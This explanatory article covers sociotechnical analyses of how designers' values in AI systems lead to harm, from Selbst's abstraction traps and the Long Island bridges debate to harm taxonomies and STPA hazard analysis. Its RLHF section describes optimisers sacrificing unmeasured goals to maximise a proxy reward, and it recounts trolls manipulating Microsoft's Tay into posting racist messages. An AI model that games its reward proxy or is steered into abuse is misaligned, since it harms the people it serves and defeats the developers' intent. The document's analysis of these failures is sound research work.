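# How values built into AI systems lead to harm: sociotechnical analyses and the interventions they support

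## What a sociotechnical analysis of AI looks at

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. When researchers analyse artificial intelligence (AI) as a sociotechnical system, they study a model (the trained program that turns inputs into predictions, text or images) along with the company that built it, the staff who act on its output, the people affected and the laws that apply to them. Much of this work is about harm. A system may pass its technical tests and still hurt people once an organisation uses it. Some researchers look for the cause in the makers' values. They study what the makers treated as worth pursuing, how that priority became part of the design, and how the design led to harm.

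The term "sociotechnical" comes from a study of coal mining. Soon after the Second World War, the owner of a large mine brought in machinery that was supposed to raise output per worker. The miners grew unhappy and slowed down, and the gain disappeared. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, recounts how researchers from the Tavistock Institute, a British research and consulting body, investigated. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug, and took pride in competing with one another. The new machines needed many workers at once, and the new measure of productivity combined everyone's output. The researchers concluded that they had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as one unit, which they called a "socio-technical system".

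Chen and Metcalf present this kind of analysis as a complement to technical work. Engineers still have to check whether the code runs, is reliable in the laboratory and meets the customer's specification. The sociotechnical questions are mostly about deployment, because the same model can help in one place and do harm in another. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the criminal courts. Officials might adopt a risk score to keep fewer people in jail. After a local election, a new government could use the same score to keep more people there, without changing the code.

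### Values, choices and harms

A value here is any property or outcome that someone treats as worth pursuing, noble or not. A delivery firm, for example, may value speed or profit. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values from norms and moral judgements. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular setting, such as "disclose your sources". Moral judgements mark conduct as right or wrong, as in "lying is wrong". Values are more abstract than norms and apply across situations.

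A design choice is a decision about goals, data, measures, interface or release that could have gone otherwise, such as leaving rest breaks out of the software that plans routes for the delivery firm's drivers. An objective is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to predict or increase, such as parcels per hour. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, as when the firm counts parcels that drivers mark "delivered" because it cannot easily count parcels that reached the right person. A harm is damage to somebody's health, income, freedom or other interests, such as when an exhausted driver crashes. An intervention is a deliberate change meant to prevent a harm, such as a rule that every route must include a break. Audits, lawsuits, laws and decisions not to build a system also count.

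Values get into systems in different ways. Some are intended, as when the firm's directors announce that speed comes first. Others come from habit or incentive, without anyone weighing speed against rest. The engineers may leave out rest breaks because last year's software had none, or because their own bonus depends on short routes. A value may also appear only in use. For example, a depot manager might start dismissing the slowest drivers based on a log of journey times that the engineers built to plan fuel purchases.

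These differences affect the remedy. Directors can drop a priority that they announced. Habit tends to outlast a change of mind at the top, so somebody has to alter the template or the bonus. New code would do little about the depot manager, who needs a rule on what managers may do with the log. (Philosophers disagree about whether the software itself can carry a value, or only the people around it.)

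### Where the boundary goes

Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and to ignore everything else. This practice, called abstraction, lets programmers reuse code. Selbst and colleagues argue that most researchers who try to build fairness into machine learning draw the boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs, even though fairness is a property of a court or an employer.

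The main example is the risk score that judges see when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Analysts with the narrowest view check how well the scores match the outcomes in the data. Those with a somewhat wider view also examine the data themselves, including defendants' race, and a vendor can then promise that the tool will keep racial disparity below some figure. But the tool only makes a recommendation, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently.

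A hypothetical example shows how the promise can fail. Suppose the tool flags 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants as high risk. Someone who tested only the model would find no disparity and report that it was fair. But if a judge then detains nine in ten of the flagged Black defendants and six in ten of the flagged white defendants, 27 of every 100 Black defendants go to jail, compared with 18 of every 100 white defendants.

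Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the Framing Trap, and they describe four others. In the Portability Trap, designers reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, which can happen even when the tool moves from one court district to another. In the Formalism Trap, they assume that a formula can capture a contested idea like fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a formula based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

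The Ripple Effect Trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour when a tool is introduced. Criminal punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score measures only one, keeping dangerous people away from others, and judges may come to give that purpose more weight because it has a number. The remaining trap, Solutionism, is assuming that the answer must be technology. Designers who start from the tool never ask whether to build it, so Selbst and colleagues suggest asking that first.

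They concede that an analyst who included every person and institution that touched a system would lose all the benefits of abstraction. They advise including at least one social element with the technical one, but leave open which to choose. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) gives more guidance. It divides the surroundings of an algorithm into the staff who operate it, the organisation that manages them, and the laws and norms that bind everyone.

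One such analysis examined the documents in which the Dutch public employment service invited bids for software to match jobseekers with work. The documents set no minimum standard of performance, gave jobseekers no way to complain about the system and did not mention discrimination law, although they dealt with privacy at some length. These omissions could lead to harm, but they are not evidence of it, since nobody had yet built the software and the service may well have a complaints procedure elsewhere.

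### The five links and the evidence for them

A full account of how a value led to a harm, and of what to do about it, has five links: the value, the design choice, the mechanism by which that choice produced the harm, the harm itself, and the intervention. Each link is a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
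| Value | Someone treated the thing as worth pursuing, or a habit or incentive favoured it | Internal documents, bonus rules, records of what the makers gave up to get it |
| Design choice | The makers could have done otherwise | Specifications, rejected versions, rival products that work differently |
| Mechanism | This choice, and not something else, produced the effect | Experiments, comparisons with similar people whom the system did not affect, logs |
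| Harm | Identifiable people ended up worse off than they would have been | Outcome records, complaints, interviews, court findings |
| Intervention | The change reduces the harm without causing a worse one | Measurements taken before and after the change |

The value is probably the hardest link to prove, though it is also the easiest to assert. The harm alone doesn't show what the makers valued, because a system that hurts poor people may have been built by people who had nothing against the poor. The trade-offs the makers chose are better evidence than their mission statement. If engineers had a slower, more accurate version and shipped the fast one, that suggests they put speed ahead of accuracy.

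Interventions can also mislead critics about what caused a harm. If a company scraps a tool and the harm stops, the tool was probably involved, but critics still do not know which part of it caused the harm or whether a smaller change would have been enough.

### A worked example: rewarding short calls

A hypothetical broadband company's support line receives reports of 1,000 new problems a day. To save money, the directors buy AI software that ranks agents by average call length, and they pay a bonus to those with the shortest calls. Saving money is the value, the ranking and the bonus are design choices, and call length is a proxy for efficiency.

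Before the software arrives, a call lasts eight minutes on average and solves the problem 80 per cent of the time. Customers whose problems aren't solved call again, with the same chance of success. Each problem therefore takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 calls on average, or ten minutes of an agent's time. Once the bonus is in place, agents hurry, and the average call falls to six minutes. But only half of the calls now solve the problem, so each problem takes two calls on average, or twelve minutes.

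Managers see on their screens that calls are 25 per cent shorter. But customers now make 2,000 calls a day instead of 1,250, so agents spend 12,000 minutes a day on calls instead of 10,000. The harm falls mainly on customers, who waste time and go longer without a connection. Six-minute calls would save the company time if more than 60 per cent of them solved the problem, but managers who record only call length cannot tell whether they do.

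Average call times also don't show how an agent became faster. Someone who takes 50 eight-minute calls a day can lower the average to about 7.2 minutes by hanging up on five customers after ten seconds, a trick that real call centre agents have used. To find out how agents became faster, an analyst would want the distribution of call lengths and the number of repeat calls, ideally for similar agents with and without the bonus.

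The company could pay for solved problems instead, or drop the bonus. It could also keep the software and change who sees the results. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies such an arrangement at a large European financial firm. AI software analysed every call, but only trainers could see the results, which they used in one-to-one coaching. The firm introduced the system to some teams before others, so the researchers could compare agents whose trainers had it with agents whose trainers did not. The data covered about 150 agents and more than 180,000 calls. Average handling time fell by about a minute, or 9 per cent, and customer satisfaction rose slightly, although the rise in satisfaction was only marginally significant.

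This firm also cared about speed. Handling time was its most important performance measure, and the training explicitly aimed to get it below 600 seconds. Yet the largest reductions in handling time came from very long calls in which agents had put clients on hold to look for help, which suggests that agents had learned something and were not just cutting customers off. However, the firm kept no figures on how often a call resolved the query, so the evidence on quality comes largely from the satisfaction ratings.

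For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece. The workers worried about new technology, but they tended to trace their troubles to managers, workplace culture and the employer's business model. Interviews cannot prove that the workers were right about the cause, but they give an analyst reason to examine workplace arrangements such as the bonus scheme before blaming the software.

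### How language models learn from human judgements

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also trained using a proxy. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, break into three steps. First, people compare the model's outputs and record which they prefer, producing preference data. Second, developers use this data to train another model, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of any new output. Third, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. In a related method, constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model ranks the outputs by those principles in place of human raters.

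The reward model's score (the reward signal) stands in for what people want, and optimising a stand-in too hard can make outcomes worse. Valenzuela and Harding summarise a proof of this by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, and an optimiser works on a measure that omits some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards, because it sacrifices the omitted features to gain more of the measured ones. The hurried agents did the same on a small scale when they gave up solved problems for short calls. Hadfield-Menell concludes from the proof that if each feature matters to a different group, a group that developers leave out can end up worse off, not just miss the benefits. How well this applies to real systems is an open question, because their features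 are often linked and improving one may improve others.

It matters whose judgements developers collect, which outputs they show to raters and what they tell raters to look for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The public's list differed significantly from the one Anthropic's researchers had written. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on the researchers' list and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

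Preference data can also hide the value an analyst is trying to find. A rater may choose an answer because it seems truer, kinder or just longer, but the record of the choice does not include the reason. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 research papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways, and their most common label for the behaviour researchers were aiming at was "underspecified". In 75 of the papers, researchers treated the task as combining and optimising preferences, and generally let the ratings stand for whatever values lay behind them.

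## Low bridges on Long Island: can a made thing carry a value?

The best-known example of a value built into an object is a set of some 200 low bridges on Long Island. They cross the parkways, landscaped roads for pleasure driving, that Robert Moses laid out towards Jones Beach, a large seaside park he had also created. Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Moses had ordered the bridges built low so that buses could not pass underneath. Without a sign or a guard, the bridges would have kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on buses, off the beach, while white families with money could drive there.

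Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two conversations decades after the bridges were built. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and measured one at eleven feet at the kerb, where he had expected fourteen. Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, so only Shapiro had direct knowledge of the order. Joerges could find no earlier source for the order.

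### The evidence about the bridges

The law already kept buses off the parkways. According to Joerges, American park authorities banned trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways everywhere, a practice that dated from nineteenth-century carriage drives. The one exception he found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus operators won access after a long fight. An engineer who expected no buses had little reason to pay for taller bridges.

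People could also reach the sea without a parkway, since Long Island already had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads when Moses began building in 1924. Joerges also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead of better beaches. The fare may have kept more people away than the bridges did.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, printed a timetable of buses to Jones Beach. They had considered publishing it on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", a remark that Berry (2015) quoted on a historians' mailing list. But the timetable refutes only the simplest version of the story. Caro had written that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip long and tiring, so he would have expected some buses to arrive. Woolgar and Cooper did not think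 they had settled what Moses intended. They compared the story to an urban legend, which people keep retelling in new forms whatever the evidence. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that his own case did not rest on Moses's intentions either. He objected that teachers were using a neat parable to support a doubtful theory about objects in general.

Two further points count in Caro's favour. The first is in his own book, where Shapiro explains why Moses wanted concrete as well as a legal ban. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023), a law student's paper on urban highways, draws attention to this explanation. Legislation can change, Shapiro said, but "you can't change a bridge after it's up". On this reading the bridges mattered despite the ban, because they were there in case a later government lifted it. The second point is that the bridges still stop buses. In 2018 a bus full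 of students returning from spring break hit a low overpass on the Southern State Parkway, the road in Caro's story, and six passengers were seriously hurt. The police said the driver evidently did not know the parkway system. The crash shows that a bridge can enforce a rule on someone who has never heard of it, though it is no evidence of what Moses wanted in the 1920s.

The other point rests on a 2017 comparison of bridge heights by Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University. He compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State with 20 on other parkways of the same period, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. The Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. This comparison is more informative than Koppelman's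 yardstick because the other parkways also excluded buses. The ban can explain why parkway bridges were generally low, but not why the Southern State's were lower than the rest.

Jacobson (2021), in *Pete Buttigieg is right*, reports that Campanella thinks the difference strengthens the charge of racism, although he allows that aesthetics may have played a part. Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings, and low stone arches suit a landscaped road. They may also have been cheaper.

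So one first-hand recollection, and a difference in height that the ban does not explain, provide some evidence that Moses meant to exclude people. The evidence that the bridges caused harm is much weaker. While the ban was in force, taller bridges would not have let any buses through. To show harm from the height alone, a historian would need to find a time when buses could lawfully have used the road but the bridges stopped them, and then estimate who stayed at home as a result. Joerges adds, based on what correspondents told him, that few poor Black people seemed to visit Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more of them drove. If that is right, something other than the bridges was keeping them away.

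The story has spread anyway. Joerges counted 151 journal citations of Winner's essay by 1998 and found versions in which the parkways had become the only way to the beach. Winner still tells the story in the preface to the second edition of his book, *The whale and the reactor* (2020), where he puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built to relieve traffic. He also writes that the story can prompt readers to look for political artefacts elsewhere, whatever they think of the bridges.

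### Winner's two claims

Winner's essay makes two separate claims, and the bridges bear only on the claim that people can settle a dispute in one group's favour by choosing a particular design. Someone who fails to persuade a legislature to exclude bus passengers can still exclude them by building bridges too low for buses. The design could have been different, and a different one would have favoured somebody else.

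A design can harm people without anyone intending it to. Winner's other examples include a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The researchers were pursuing efficient harvesting in an industry where large growers were best placed to profit from it, and Winner did not accuse them of wanting to ruin small farmers. The harvester is probably a better model for studying AI than the bridges, since developers of harmful systems seldom want the harm.

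Winner's other claim is that some technologies require a certain political order, or at least fit one much better than another, however they are designed. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which a country can hardly keep without a strict chain of command. He treats nuclear power in a similar way and contrasts it with solar power, which small communities can run for themselves. The claim is weaker for nuclear power, because several democracies have run reactors for decades without giving up elections. Winner distinguishes technologies that strictly require a political arrangement from those that are only highly compatible with it, and arrangements needed inside the plant from those needed in society at large. A reactor may well require strict discipline in its control room without requiring much of the wider society.

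If this stronger claim holds, reformers who object to the social order a technology requires can only refuse the technology. They can ask for a different design when the current one merely favours one side. Most disputes about AI and harm are of the second kind, because somebody could have given the model a different objective or shown its output to different people.

### A job advert that fewer women saw

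The philosophical positions are easier to compare on a single AI case. *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, studied an online advert for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted men and women to see it equally, but fewer women than men saw it, even though the women who did were at least as likely as men to click on it.

The explanation was the auction that runs each time a user loads a page. Advertisers set their maximum bids in advance, and the software picks a winner based on those bids and a prediction of how likely the user is to click. Many firms want to reach young women because they are valuable customers, so showing them an ad costs more. Software that looks for the cheapest clicks therefore tends to show ads to men.

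Suppose an employer bids 20 cents to show its advert to anyone under 35. A cosmetics firm bids 30 cents for women of that age, and the best rival bid for men is 15 cents. If all the adverts are equally likely to attract a click, the employer's advert is shown to all of the men and none of the women, although the employer bid the same for both and the auction rule doesn't depend on sex. Real bids vary from page to page, so the real gap was much smaller. The study measured who saw the advert, not who got a job, and the harm, if there was any, was that some women lost a chance to apply.

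### Where the values lie

The philosopher Joseph Pitt would say that this software has no values at all. His 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" defends the neutrality thesis, which holds that technological artefacts neither have nor contain values. For Pitt, a value is something that a person or group endorses and that moves them to act, and objects can't endorse anything. He says that readers who look for the value in Moses's overpass will see stone and pavement. He also argues that many people make many decisions in producing an object, so there is no good reason to pick out one person's value as the one inside it. For example, the same bridge arch could express prejudice, thrift or a taste for rustic stonework.

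The obvious objection is that a low bridge stops buses and lets cars through, whoever is driving. Pitt can accept that objects have such effects while denying that they hold values. In the advert case he would direct attention to the platform's managers, who chose the auction, and the firms that bid more to reach women. This helps assign responsibility. It becomes an evasion only when a company argues that its choice of software made no difference because software has no values. The choice did make a difference here, since the employer's advert would have reached more women under a different delivery rule with the same people bidding.

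Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum avoided the question of what objects can contain and asked how unfairness gets into software. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) they call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three sources:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from individuals and enters the system through its design. One program encoded the British Nationality Act of 1981. Under the act, an unmarried British mother could pass on her citizenship and an unmarried British father could not, and the program faithfully applied the same rule.
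- Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers handle them. Travel agents once booked flights from screens that could show only a few at a time. They mostly chose from the first screen, so the rule for ordering flights cost some airlines business.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users or their circumstances have changed. The procedure that matched American medical graduates with hospitals dated from a time when few women studied medicine. Later many couples applied for posts near each other, and the procedure served them worse than it served single applicants.

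The job advert could fall under more than one category. Firms wanted to reach young women before the auction existed, which suggests pre-existing bias. But the auction arguably did no injustice while it sold cosmetics, and the trouble began when the platform used it for jobs, which suggests emergent bias. The remedy depends on the diagnosis. The platform could stop bids from affecting who sees a job if the bids are the problem, or deliver job adverts by a separate method if the new use is. Because one harm can have causes in several categories, they work best as a list of places to look.

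In *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020), Ibo van de Poel argues that an artefact can embody a value, but only if, roughly, its designers designed it for that value and its use tends to promote the value because of how they designed it. A sandbank that happens to hold back the sea does not embody safety, because nobody designed it. A dike that engineers meant to be safe but built out of loose sand does not embody safety either, because it will not hold. Van de Poel also distinguishes between the value designers intend, the value the design embodies, and the value people realise when they use it.

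By this standard the advert auction embodies cost-effectiveness, because its designers wanted cheap clicks and it delivers them. It does not embody a preference for men, since nobody designed it for that. This seems a fair way to describe the platform's engineers, but it leaves the harm outside the embodied values. An investigator who listed only what the system was designed to promote would miss the women who never saw the advert. The test has a peculiar result for the bridges too. If Shapiro was right, they embody exclusion, provided that they do tend to exclude, but identical bridges would not if Moses only wanted to save money. A historian has to study the archives as well as the bridges to decide which is the case.

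Van de Poel adds that some AI systems, unlike bridges, keep learning after release, and that this learning can remove a value their designers succeeded in building in. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, shows how fast a learning system can change. Internet trolls worked together to feed it abuse, it was soon publishing racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Similarly, an advert system that at first reached men and women equally could stop doing so as it learned from new clicks. Testing before release cannot detect changes that happen later, and Van de Poel concludes that developers have to monitor such systems in use and redesign them when necessary.

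Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the idea that values can be embedded in technology. Values, they argue, are what people consider important, and their meaning shifts. Respect for persons, for example, did not come to require informed consent from patients in medical experiments until the 1970s. Code is a different kind of thing from values. A programmer can write 0 for "male" and 1 for "female", but the digits mean that only because people agree that they do. A search of the auction's code would not turn up any gender bias either, because the result also depended on what firms were willing to pay and on the beliefs about women as shoppers that lay behind their bids.

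They press the point with Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down incoming missiles. Suppose it embodies the value of defending Israeli lives, and Hamas then finds a tactic that gets missiles through. The code hasn't changed, so it would be odd to say that the system no longer embodies that value. Van de Poel answers that the system still embodies the value but no longer realises it, much as a sound dike may fail in an extraordinary flood. That answer works if the flood really is extraordinary, but if every later flood is as high, it means little to say that the dike still has the potential to keep people safe.

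The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Van de Poel also counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system. Johnson and Verdicchio do not mind if engineers talk among themselves about a line of code as if it carried a value. They worry that the public will hear such talk and conclude that better code alone will fix the problem.

Better code would be part of the remedy for the job advert. The platform could require every job advert to reach men and women in equal numbers, but this would cost more. If the winner of an auction pays what the runner-up bid, 1,000 views by men cost the employer $150 in the example above. If half the views had to be by women, the employer would have to outbid the cosmetics firm for them, and 1,000 views would cost $225. Programmers can write the new rule in an afternoon, but managers or lawmakers would have to decide whether the employer or the platform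 should pay the extra $75.

### What an analyst of harm needs from the dispute

An analyst tracing a harm can usually leave open whether the value is in the object. The analyst has to show that the design made an outcome more likely, and all the positions allow that a design can do this. The term "embedded value" is safe if it means only a value that a system's design tends to promote in use. Pitt would dislike the term, but he could restate it as a claim about effects.

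The analyst has to establish how the outcome would have changed with a different design, or with the same design in different surroundings. More women would see the advert if the platform changed its delivery rule while the bids stayed the same, or if firms stopped paying extra to reach women while the rule stayed the same. The software and the market are both causes, and a reformer can work on either. With the bridges, bus passengers would have gained nothing from raising the arches while the ban stood, or from lifting the ban while the arches stayed low, so a critic who blames only the arches or only the ban is likely to propose a remedy that fails.

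Intention is a separate matter that affects blame and sometimes legal liability, and it may help predict what the same people will do next. In terms of the five links from value to intervention, the bridge story has some evidence for the value and almost none for the harm, although it became famous as proof of both.

Joerges argues instead that the power of a built thing comes from rules about who may use it, and only rarely from its shape. This seems right for the parkways, where a ban kept buses off day to day. But rules have to be enforced, and sometimes a design does that, as it did for the students on the bus. Much software works this way. An online form that rejects addresses without a postcode turns some people away, even if no rule makes them ineligible.

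### Value sensitive design

If designs can favour some values over others, designers can try to choose which. Friedman and her colleagues began developing a method for this, called value sensitive design, in the 1990s. Designers who use it have to believe only that paying attention to values early on can change how a system later affects people. They do not have to settle whether a made thing can itself carry a value.

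Designers using the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, they ask whom the system will affect and what the values at stake mean. In empirical work, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what those people care about and how they behave. In technical work, they examine how particular features support or hinder a value.

In an early project from 2002, Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten asked what it would take for people to consent meaningfully to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can use to track them. They answered that, among other conditions, people must receive the relevant information, understand it and be free to refuse. They found that existing browsers fell short of these conditions. A browser might, for instance, ask for permission without explaining what a cookie was for, or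 ask so often that refusing became a nuisance. So they turned the abstract value of consent into features that somebody could check, in a tool for the Mozilla browser that showed cookies in a side panel as they arrived, and tested the tool with users.

Value sensitive design also asks designers to consider indirect stakeholders, the people who are affected by a system but never use it. This would have helped with the job advert. The users of the auction are advertisers, and the women who never saw the advert had no way of knowing they had cause to complain. A team that had listed these women as stakeholders in advance could have counted views by sex from the first day.

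Alan Borning, one of the method's developers, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that its practitioners tended to treat certain values as universal when their meaning varies from place to place. Johnson and Verdicchio think some of its followers confuse process with product, since a team can discuss fairness at every meeting and still release an unfair system. The method also gives designers no power over their employer. If a team finds that equal delivery of job adverts would cost 50 per cent more, the company can still keep the cheaper auction.

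## Frameworks for tracing a value to a harm

Value sensitive design is for teams that are still building a system. An analyst who comes in later usually knows only the harm, such as people losing work, or only the value, such as a company's preference for fast releases, and has to trace the connection to the other. Four published procedures help with different parts of this search. A taxonomy of harms classifies what happened to people. A list of sources of harm along the machine learning life cycle helps identify the stage of development where the harm began. Hazard analysis, from safety engineering, connects a harm to whoever could have prevented it. Structural transparency, proposed in 2026, concerns the values of the organisations behind a system.

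### A taxonomy of harms

Researchers had given many names to similar harms, so a team checking a product had no common list to work from. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) compiled one from the literature in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They searched an index of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 unique articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations in those articles and searching other organisations' publications. After dropping 38 that were off the subject or unavailable in full, they had 172.

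Two researchers recorded how each source described harm and added a code whenever they met a new kind. The team merged labels that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest. They repeated the grouping three times and tried drafts out on product managers, engineers, ethicists and social scientists. They ended up with 20 types of harm in five groups:

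- Representational harms reinforce the low status of a social group. In one study, adverts containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for typically Black first names than for typically white ones.
- Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or money, as when recruitment software ranks men's CVs above women's.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. Speech recognition systems in one study had a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.
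- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's privacy, health or sense of control. One app user who had miscarried kept getting adverts for maternity clothes and had no way to make them stop.
- Social system harms affect whole societies. Examples include automated accounts that spread disinformation, and the energy and water that AI systems consume.

Researchers already largely agreed on how to define representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. The team developed the categories of interpersonal and social system harms only while sorting its material, and the boundaries of these two categories are less settled.

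To use the taxonomy, an analyst lists everyone a system affects, including people who never use it, and considers the 20 types of harm for each of them. The job advert that fewer women saw would go under "opportunity loss", an allocative harm. When a case involves several harms, Shelby and colleagues advise analysts to record all of them. For example, a speech recogniser that misunderstands Black speakers gives them poor service, and it may also keep them from getting jobs if an employer uses it to screen video applications.

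The list has gaps. The paper acknowledges that the list reflects academic research with a mostly Western outlook, and that a team using it may stop imagining harms that are not on it. The definitions are also narrower than the everyday meaning of harm. Allocative harm, for instance, is defined as affecting historically marginalised groups. Software that wrongly stopped the pension of someone outside those groups would do the same damage, so an analyst who wants to treat like cases alike has to read the definition more broadly.

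### Sources of harm along the life cycle

After naming a harm, the analyst has to find the design choice behind it. Harini Suresh and John Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021) begins with two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because the original data had too few. The other has built a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, based on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model underrates women, so he also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

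Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm. The first three in the table below arise while people generate the data, and the other four while they build, test and use the model.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data describe an unfair world | Software that learns word meanings from ordinary text links nurses with women and engineers with men |
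| Representation bias | The sample leaves out part of the population | About 45 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States and about 1 per cent from China |
| Measurement bias | A proxy fits some groups worse than others | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch some districts more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general language tool takes a local rapper's lyrics for threats when young people in Chicago post them |
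| Learning bias | The training method gains one thing at the expense of another | Some methods of protecting privacy reduce accuracy most for small groups |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people affected | Face analysis software did well on test sets that contained few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built for | Courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

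These categories are finer than Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias and easier to test, because each predicts a different result. If more data on women closes the gap, the gap probably came from the sample. If the gap remains, the colleague with the hiring model could compare the old ratings with how well the people hired did their jobs. If women did better than their ratings predicted, that would suggest the ratings were the problem.

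Knowing the stage at which a harm began does not explain why the team made the choice that led to it. Developers might use arrest records because they think arrests are what matters, or only because the records were free, and the measurement bias would be the same.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis brings in the people who make such decisions. Older methods in safety engineering divided a machine into parts and looked for the part that might fail. They worked less well for software, which can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to a crash. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it. With John Thomas she then developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which engineers have used in aviation, nuclear power and space flight. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From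 Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses, meaning things of value that the people concerned could lose. Then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. Include only what the organisation has some control over. A firm repairing a roof can put a fence around that roof, but not around the neighbour's.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. A controller may be a person, a team or a piece of software.
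3. Take each control action (an instruction or constraint that a controller imposes) and work out when it would create a hazard. The controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
4. For each of these unsafe control actions, work out how it could come about. The controller may have misunderstood the situation, for example, or received no feedback. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and the analyst uses them to write safety requirements.

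Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried the method on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, to learn what could go wrong when professional artists use them. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated these models or managed their release. Part of the analysis covers the preparation of training data, in which a company filters a large collection of captioned images to remove what it doesn't want.

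Rismani and colleagues derived six losses from what the artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. An analyst will not find hazards for a loss that nobody listed, and the six do not include the loss of an artist's income or of control over artwork that developers use for training, although Rismani and colleagues mention both concerns elsewhere in the paper. They then identified three hazards: the training data might contain poor matches between images and captions, contain harmful material, or lack diversity.

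The control structure has three controllers. A "responsible ML" (machine learning) team decides what the dataset should and should not contain and gives its requirements to the product team. The product team designs filters and sets their thresholds, and the automated filter removes images and captions. The analysis identified 22 unsafe control actions. Many involved filters removing too much or too little, but in one, the responsible ML team might send its requirements too late for the product team to build the right filters. This delay could contribute to all three hazards.

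The loss scenarios explain how the delay might happen. The responsible ML team may have too many reviews to do at once, the product team may not have told it what the model is for, or everyone may assume that the product schedule comes first. *From Silos to Systems* presents a later version of the case, in which an analyst gives the safety requirements to product managers, who pass them to the data scientists. In this version, the analyst may run out of time before the launch.

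Engineers cannot fix this by improving the filter, because managers control the handover. Managers also usually have more say over the launch date. They could postpone the launch, hire more reviewers or forbid filtering before the requirements arrive. The diagram also shows no way for data scientists to report back to the analyst, so Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a formal step for approving data quality.

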